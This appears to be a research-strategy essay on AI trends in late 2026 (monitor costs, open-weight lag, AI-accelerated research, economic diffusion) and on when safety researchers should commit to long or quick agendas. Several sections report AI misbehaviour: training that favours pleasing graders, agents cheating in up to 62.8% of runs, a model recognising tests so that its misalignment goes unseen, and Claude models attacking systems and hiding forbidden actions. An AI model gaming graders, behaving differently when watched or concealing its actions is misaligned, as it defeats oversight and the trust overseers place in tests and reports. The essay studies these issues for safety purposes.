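Cheaper computation gives defenders limited help because it lowers the cost of running AI agents as well as the cost of monitoring them. A monitor that uses one-twentieth as much computation as the agent it watches adds 5% to the company's computing bill at any price, and the company will probably respond to lower prices by running more agents. Someone who wants companies to adopt a monitor should therefore reduce its cost relative to the agent's rather than wait for prices to fall.

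### The lag of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so its maker can't recall it or monitor how people use it. Many plans for preventing misuse rely on these models staying some distance behind the best closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare.

How far open-weight models lag depends on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to estimate the gap at about three months on 3 December. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best American one was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap for hacking skills.

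The two estimates also differ in date. Epoch AI published its figure in October, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap in hacking may since have narrowed. It may have narrowed less than the general gap, because Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which is still far above the previous model's 33%.

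A lag in months can also stay constant while the difference in ability grows. A model three months behind the leader has about 59% of the leader's time horizon if horizons double every four months, but only about 35% if they double every two months.

Open-weight models have stayed close to the leading models so far, but only because a few companies choose to publish their weights, and any of them could stop at any time. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights. A researcher should expect that strong open-weight models will probably exist and will trail the leaders by between a few months and a year.

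For some decisions, that range is narrow enough that measuring the lag more precisely wouldn't help. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to install a defence against a new kind of AI-assisted attack. If they start when a closed model first shows it can help with the attack, they will be late whether the lag is three months or seven, so the team developing the defence has to start before then.

### AI that speeds up AI research

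Current AI trends mostly arose while people did nearly all of the research. If AI does much of it, part of what produced those trends will have changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence that this change has begun. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, a period that already included the faster progress that began in 2024.

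The public part of the case depends mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on this index, METR found progress since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Its models may also be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

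METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in the rate. He rules that explanation out because of unreleased models.

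Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Both organisations used the same company's data, so a researcher should treat their estimates as one piece of evidence.

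Few people predicted the acceleration. In May 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling a company's progress requires much more than doubling its researchers' productivity. A model's abilities depend on its training computation and on the algorithms that make good use of it. Suppose each has supplied half a unit of progress a year. If computation keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to supply one and a half units a year to double the total from one to two, so progress in algorithms has to triple.

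Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

progress in algorithms = √(labour × computation for experiments)

If computation for experiments stays the same, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

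The agreement is interesting but weak, because the answer depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate. Under the same assumptions, a true acceleration of 1.3 would require 2.6 times the labour, and one of 3 would require 25 times. The staff's reports could also be wrong, as the programmers' were in METR's 2025 trial. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

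How progress affects the speed of later research matters more to a forecaster than the present speed. Suppose research now moves at twice its old pace, and a milestone would take six more years at the old pace. If the speed stays at two, the milestone arrives in 36 months. If each old-pace year of progress makes research 50% faster, the six years take 6, 4, 2.7, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.8 months, or about 16 months in total. If ideas become harder to find and each of those years makes research 10% slower, the total is about 48 months. All three futures look the same today, and forecasters can't use records from 2019 to 2025 to tell them apart because AI did little of the research then.

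METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. The present speed matters even without feedback, since the straight-line forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no further acceleration and still reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk.

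There is a clear mechanism for research to speed up, and a strong incentive, since every AI company wants faster research. The evidence for a large effect covers about a year at one company, and the rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Researchers should therefore treat any date based on older trends as less certain in both directions, and give extra weight to work that would be useful if research sped up sharply, such as testing whether AI can be trusted to do safety research.

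### Models that please their grader

Some safety plans depend on how models behave as well as on what they can do. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Researchers have long worried that this could teach a model to seek the grader's approval instead of doing what its users want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested this on OpenAI's o3. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of the model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

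One run of one model is little evidence for a general tendency, but there is also a plausible reason to expect one. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind can earn reward 100 times, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn it 1,000 times. With 100 kinds of task, the trick can earn reward only ten times, but the habit can still earn it 1,000 times. Companies want models that can do many things, so they have a reason to keep making training more varied.

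The two papers aren't fully independent, since researchers from Apollo and OpenAI worked on both. In a good test, another team would use the framework to predict the result of repeating the o3 experiment on a different company's model, and then run the experiment.

Finished models vary far more than they would if reward-seeking followed a simple law. The security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026).

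| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Google made models near both ends of this range, so knowing which company made a model doesn't reliably tell you where it falls. The tracker and the o3 experiment are consistent, because the experiment used versions without safety training and the tracker covers models that companies sell. Customers dislike agents that cheat, so companies have a reason to train them not to.

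A low cheating rate is also hard to interpret. A reward-seeking model will behave honestly whenever its grader seems likely to catch and punish cheating, so good behaviour in a test fits both an honest model and a reward-seeking one. A researcher could distinguish them by giving a model the same opportunity to cheat in two settings, one with signs that its work will be checked and one without. If it cheats in 1% of runs in the first and 20% in the second, training has probably taught it to base its behaviour on the chance of being caught. Such studies need many runs when cheating is rare. At a rate of 0.8%, a team needs about 370 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

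Reinforcement learning seems likely to keep pushing models towards reward-seeking for as long as companies rely on it, though the evidence is still early. How often models cheat can change from one release to the next. The tendency is therefore a reason to work on better graders and on tests that a model can't recognise, but not to design a monitor around one model's behaviour.

### Slow spread through the economy

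AI has changed the wider economy much less than it has changed software and mathematics, as most forecasters expected. Todd reports that AI assisted with about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, a little more than the 4% most forecasters had predicted.

The best models still can't replace an ordinary employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of ability, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee useful work. But Epoch AI's tasks are only one kind of office work, and models may meet a different employer's standard sooner.

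Revenue points towards faster change. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, while AI 2027 had expected its leading company to be earning $38 billion by then. Revenue this high is still consistent with little visible effect on the economy, because the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached by July is only about a third of 1% of America's yearly output of roughly $30 trillion. If their combined revenue tripled every year, it would equal about 3% of that output by July 2028. If it grew fivefold every year, it would equal about 8%, and the effect on the economy would be easy to see.

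The claim that AI spreads through society more slowly than its abilities improve has held up. This happens because organisations need time to change how they work. Nobody has good evidence for Narayanan's expectation that the delay will last for decades. It could also shrink, because organisations might need to change less to use a more capable AI, much as they change less for a new employee than for a new machine.

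The delay is shorter inside AI companies, which adopt their own products first, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks gives no protection against an accident inside Anthropic or OpenAI. It gives little protection against criminals either. A researcher who studies how hospitals should supervise AI can reasonably expect the work to be useful for several years, while one who studies how AI companies use their own agents should assume that the agents are already in use.

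### Safety that depends on weak models

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those with aims their makers didn't intend) was low. Anthropic had previously called it very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

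The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

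A low risk that depends on limited capabilities fails the test of a known cause, because those limits are disappearing. Models are handling longer tasks, research is getting faster, and AI companies are spending billions of dollars to remove the limits. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. The overall risk is 0.05%. If the next model is equally likely to be misaligned and faces the same safeguards, but has a 30% chance of being capable enough, the risk is 30 times higher, at 1.5%.

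The change might also come without much warning. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report covered models up to 15 July, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since.

Models too weak to do catastrophic harm are safer to study, so now is a good time to run experiments in which a model tries to evade its monitors. But it would be a mistake to choose a project on the assumption that the risk will stay low, or to treat a year without incidents as evidence that the safeguards work.

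### What each trend can support

| Dynamic | Direction | Rate | Consequence | Research choices it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes longer checkable tasks | Strong | Weak; sped up around 2024 | Unclear for work that needs judgement | Monitors and tests for long tasks; no fixed deadlines |
| More AI computing power sold | Strong while buyers expect profits | Weak; slowed after 2023 | Poor guide to abilities | Tools for tracking and verifying chips |
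| A given ability gets cheaper | Strong | Varies greatly by benchmark | Dangerous abilities reach more people | Defences against cheap misuse; monitors that cost little relative to the agent |
| Open-weight models follow closed ones | Fairly strong; depends on a few companies | Roughly three to seven months, by measure and date | Refusals by closed models buy limited time | Defences begun before a closed model has the ability |
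| AI speeds up AI research | Fairly strong; one year of data from one company | Very uncertain, 1.3 to 3 times | Could break every older extrapolation | Safety work that AI can help with; checks on AI researchers |
| Reinforcement learning favours pleasing the grader | Plausible; few experiments | Unknown; cheating ranges from 0.8% to 62.8% | Good behaviour in tests may mislead | Better graders; tests that models can't recognise |
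| AI spreads slowly through the economy | Good so far | Years, perhaps not decades | No protection inside AI companies or against criminals | Multi-year work on how ordinary organisations use AI |
| Misalignment risk is low because models are weak | Expected to fail | Unknown; could be sudden | Past safety says little about stronger models | Experiments that are safe only with today's models |

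## What committing early and waiting each cost

A researcher can use the trends of late 2026 to work out which projects are likely to stay useful, but not whether to start a long one now or wait until the dates are clearer. She may spend years on work that arrives too late if she starts now, but waiting may leave her too little time to do the work. Which mistake is worse depends on how long the work takes, how much she would lose by switching, and how much she will learn from the next piece of evidence.

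### The value of waiting

Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to come soon or late. A long agenda is worth 0 if AI comes soon and 10 if it comes late, while a quick agenda is worth 6 if AI comes soon and 3 if it comes late. The long agenda averages 5 and the quick one 4.5, so someone who has to choose today should narrowly prefer the long one.

She could also wait for a signal, such as the results of next year's models, and choose then. Let p be the chance that the signal is right, whichever way it points. If AI is coming soon, a correct signal leads her to the quick agenda and a payoff of 6, and a wrong one leads her to the long agenda and nothing. If AI is coming late, she gets 10 after a correct signal and 3 after a wrong one. Her average payoff is

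½ × 6p + ½ × [10p + 3(1 − p)] = 6.5p + 1.5

A perfect signal would therefore give her 8. If waiting reduces what she achieves by 20%, she gets 0.8 × (6.5p + 1.5), which is more than 5 only when p is above about 73%. Because she began with even odds, p is also how sure she will be after seeing the signal. So she should wait only if she expects the signal to make her more than about 73% sure of one case or the other.

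| Cost of waiting | How often the signal must be right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 20% | 73% |
| 30% | 87% |
| More than 37.5% | No signal is good enough |

Even a free signal helps her only if it is right at least 54% of the time. If it were less accurate, she would choose the long agenda whatever it showed.

A lost year matters more when few years remain, so a single percentage for the loss from waiting is too simple. Suppose waiting reduces her payoff by 50% if AI comes soon and by 10% if it comes late. Her average payoff becomes 4.65p + 1.35, and the threshold rises to about 79%.

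Rapid change therefore shortens the wait for evidence, but if advanced AI really is close, each month of waiting also uses up a larger share of the time left. It can be a reason to wait or a reason to commit, depending on the signal a researcher is waiting for. A researcher who put off her choice for three months, from August to November 2026, got METR's report on Anthropic. One who waited nine months for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel to revise its views got very little.

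Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want forecasters to follow many indicators in real time, more like financial traders, and they consider the automation of AI research the indicator most relevant to rapid gains. Following it closely would shorten the wait but wouldn't make an ambiguous reading clearer.

Waiting can also turn into a habit. If the signal is ambiguous, she faces the same choice with 20% less to gain, and the same reasoning may lead her to wait again. After two waits, even a perfect signal leaves her with 8 × 0.64, or 5.12, barely more than she would have got by committing at the start, and after three it leaves her with 4.1. She can guard against this by setting a date on which she will choose with whatever evidence she has.

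The loss from waiting can also increase suddenly. If the long agenda takes six years and "late" means seven, she can wait one year and still finish, but if she waits two, the agenda is worth nothing in either case. Before she decides to wait, she should work out the latest date she could start the long agenda and still finish it.

### Starting before the signal arrives

In the model, waiting means doing nothing, but a researcher can start one agenda and switch if the signal is unfavorable. Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time, and switching loses 20% of the value of the agenda she moves to.

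| Plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Commit to the quick agenda | 4.5 |
| Commit to the long agenda | 5.0 |
| Wait, then choose | 5.4 |
| Start the quick agenda, switch if the signal points to late | 5.9 |
| Start the long agenda, switch if the signal points to soon | 6.2 |

Starting either agenda is better than waiting, because she loses the 20% only if she switches. Starting the long agenda remains better than waiting as long as switching would lose her less than about half the value of the quick agenda.

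Researchers may lose more by switching from long to quick work than the other way round. Someone who gives up a doctorate may lose a supervisor, a salary and the half-finished work, while someone between three-month projects can leave easily. If moving from quick to long work loses only 10%, starting with the quick agenda yields 6.3 and becomes the better plan.

She can learn some things only by doing the work. Suppose the long agenda is worth 20 in the late case if its central idea is sound and nothing if it isn't. The odds are even, so its average value in the late case is still 10. Six months of work would show whether the idea is sound. If it is, she continues, for an average of 10 over the soon and late cases. If it isn't, she moves to the quick agenda and gets 0.8 × 4.5, or 3.6. Her overall average is 6.8, more than the 6.4 she would get by waiting for a perfect signal about dates.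 A researcher who doubts both the date and the idea may therefore do better to test the idea than to wait for evidence about the date.

All these results are sensitive to the payoffs, which in practice are guesses. Suppose AI tools helped her finish enough of the long agenda to raise its value in the soon case from 0 to 2. Committing to it would then yield 6. If waiting for a signal reduced the payoff by 20%, the signal would have to be right 91% of the time to match that.

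### Which timelines to act on

The model gives the soon and late cases equal probability, but a person might reasonably plan more for one than the other. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney distinguishes a timeline's probability from its leverage, the field's term for how much impact a person could have if that timeline came true. He thinks leverage has received far less attention than probability.

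A researcher can estimate how much of her work's expected good comes from each period by multiplying the chance that advanced AI arrives then by the good her work would do if it did. Suppose she gives 25% to arrival before 2029, 45% to 2029–2035 and 30% to later, and thinks her work would do three times as much good in the first period as in the second, and half as much in the third as in the second. The products are 0.75, 0.45 and 0.15, so about 56% of the expected good comes from the first period, even though she gives it only a 25% chance. For a funder with the same forecast who could do twice as much good in the middle period as in either of the others, the shares would be 17%, 62% and 21%.

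Several of Delaney's reasons favour work aimed at short timelines. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had the chance to work on safety, so each contributes more. Researchers can also picture the relevant AI and the people in charge of it better than they could if it arrived in 2040. He also thinks it is easier to switch from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the reverse, although some work, such as building a community, can't be rushed at the end.

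On the other side, many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later. Some work, such as certain international agreements, has to happen in sequence, and other work needs years of growth to pay off. Delaney adds that advocates of AI safety rules may have better prospects under a later government if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to them.

Beliefs about the level of risk can favour planning for either short or long timelines. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may believe that most of the danger lies in unusually short timelines, and so focus on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may believe that humanity survives only if AI comes late, and so focus on that case. Delaney compares this second argument to a logistic curve, on which effort matters most when the chance of a good outcome is near 50%. For instance, effort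 that raises the chance from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by about 1.22. The same effort would raise a 2% chance only to 2.4%, and a 95% chance to 95.9%. Two people can therefore agree on when AI is likely to arrive but plan for different dates, because they disagree about how dangerous each would be.

Delaney finds the reasons to plan for short timelines a bit stronger and leans towards acting on the 30th percentile of one's timeline. In the invented timeline used earlier, which has a median in early 2030, that is around September 2028. He admits that picking one date is a simplification and that, in theory, people should weigh the effects of their actions across all possible dates.

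Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is a good one, a factor many people leave out. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. For the 2027 case, they worry most about a handful of people seizing power during a very fast transition, and for the 2045 case, about the greater influence of authoritarian governments. Taylor estimates that the future saved is worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and MacAskill estimates 54% more. On MacAskill's figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as cutting it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

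They find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately pass that test. They doubt that funders do, because spending tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two is hard. For work that aims to improve the future if no takeover happens, they tentatively favour timelines of ten years or more.

These estimates are very uncertain. One factor is the chance that people with good enough values hold power in the 2027 case, which Taylor put at 57% and MacAskill at 16%. Their final ratios are similar only because each person's estimates were fairly consistent across dates. They also say that the 2027 case could have come out ahead if they had used a slightly different model or made the estimates on another day. Their conceptual point is sound, but a ratio of 1.3 is too uncertain to justify a student turning down a doctorate.

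Community growth is another reason to start some long projects now. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies many AI safety researchers and funders, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, a community grows to between two and six times its size in eight years. Outreach to students could therefore have a large effect by 2035, but someone who starts direct research that year will be one of many more people doing it.

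### One researcher and the whole field

People with the same beliefs about AI timelines should often choose different work. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, because internal policy at those companies can matter almost immediately. He thinks secondary-school students should focus on longer ones, because they can do little before 2028.

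The field as a whole has a further reason to divide its effort, because the hundredth person on an agenda usually adds less than the first. Suppose 100 researchers choose between the quick and long agendas of the model, and the value of each agenda grows with the square root of the number of people on it. With n people on the quick agenda, the total is

4.5√n + 5√(100 − n)

This is greatest when about 45 people do quick work and 55 do long work. If everyone reasoned alone and picked the agenda with the higher average, all 100 would choose the long one.

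A newcomer should therefore look at where people already work. If 80 people were on quick work and 20 on long work, one more person would add more than twice as much to the long work as to the quick work. This rule is hard to apply to AI safety because people disagree about how the field divides its effort, and Delaney suggests that somebody should find out. A reader of Delaney's post proposed listing specific projects against timelines, with a rough estimate of leverage for each pair. Funders could then see which projects do well on every timeline and where leverage is high but few people work.

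### Founders who learned to test their assumptions

There is some experimental evidence on whether people can learn when to change course, although it comes from start-ups. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020) describes a trial with 116 Italian start-ups. Every founder attended ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. Half of them, chosen at random, also learned to write down a theory of why their business should succeed, derive predictions from it and test them, as a scientist would.

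*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined that trial with three more in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms. One London founder who sold consumer electronics theorized that customers only wanted a problem solved and didn't care about technical details. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others simply as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

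Founders with the scientific training were 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their project, and abandoned it about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. They were also 8.3 points more likely to make exactly one radical change to what they sold or whom they sold it to, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. In the original trial, the training seemed simply to lead to more radical changes, but the later trials didn't confirm this. The effect on abandonment was small and uncertain in the original trial and larger in all three later ones.

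Trained founders earned about €7,000 more on average. Many of the firms had no revenue and one earned almost €1.5 million, so a few successes may account for much of the difference.

Camuffo and colleagues count abandonment as a good result because it frees founders from weak projects, but they couldn't observe what the abandoned projects would have become. They followed firms for 16 months at most, and many good long-term bets look bad after 16 months. Founders can also learn from customers within weeks, while AI alignment theorists have no such quick feedback. The trials are decent evidence that people who state and test their assumptions stop sooner and change direction less erratically, but poor evidence about whether to give up on a project that nobody could test within 16 months.

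### Two changes of direction in interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a single large change in 2025, after a disappointing period with sparse autoencoders, tools meant to break a model's internal activity into a small number of recognisable concepts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that his team spent six months in early 2024 working to improve the tools' scores for reconstructing that activity, and that he didn't learn much from it.

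The team learned more once it tested what the tools could do on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for something that will matter later. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but much simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. Nanda now aims to give open-ended exploration two weeks before checking it against an objective task. On that schedule, the team would have checked its work about 13 times in the first half of 2024.

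Nanda was also impressed by Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that showed no misalignment in the company's tests because it could tell they were tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts about being tested with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference, the model seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, and they could again look for misalignment. This crude method owed little to the ambitious attempt to understand whole networks, but it did require people used to working with a model's internals. Nanda counts that experience among the things interpretability researchers can still offer, so the earlier years of work still had some value.

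Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and that Nanda thought its most ambitious vision was probably dead.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. A complete account of a model's workings had proved difficult, but Lindsey also cites events as reasons for the change. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what had driven those decisions. OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's researchers were also making progress on translating internal activity into text. The company already uses such tools in its monitors, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main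 defence.

In the model's terms, Google DeepMind's team got its signal mostly from its own work, while Anthropic's team got much of its signal from incidents and new models. Both teams lost fairly little by switching because their skills carried over. Neither can show that it changed at the right time, since nobody knows what another two years of its old programme would have produced.

The agenda of fully understanding neural networks may now be neglected enough that one more person would add a lot, but the reason for the neglect matters too. Two of the teams that knew the agenda best moved away from it. This is evidence against it, though weaker than two independent judgments would be, because the teams read and admire each other's work. The agenda would suit someone who has an approach those teams didn't try and who can say what result within a year would make them stop.

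### A long bet that paid

Neural networks were once an unfashionable long-term bet. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised the standard method of training them in 1986, but by the early 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred other techniques, which did as well or better on the small datasets of the time. Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others kept working on neural networks. In 2012, Hinton and two students entered one in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. It made errors on about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the next best team's system, and most researchers in the field soon switched to neural networks.

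A researcher who compared test scores in 2005 and dropped neural networks would have judged their performance at the time correctly but missed how well they would do in 2012. The main change between those years was a greater supply of fast graphics chips and labelled photographs, with over a million photographs in the contest's training set. Hinton and the others succeeded because they were still working on neural networks, with students who knew how to train them, when the chips and data arrived.

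But persistence alone is a poor guide. In 1984, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense as rules that a computer could use, and he worked on it until his death in 2023. By then, language models had learned much of the same knowledge from ordinary text.

Neural networks and Cyc looked like different bets well before either was settled. Neural networks were already reading cheques for American banks in the 1990s, so their supporters had a working product. The resources they still lacked were getting cheaper every year, while Cyc depended on hand-written rules, the kind of approach Sutton warns against. Some of this is hindsight, but a researcher with a long-term agenda can write down what it still lacks and check each year whether that is getting easier to obtain.
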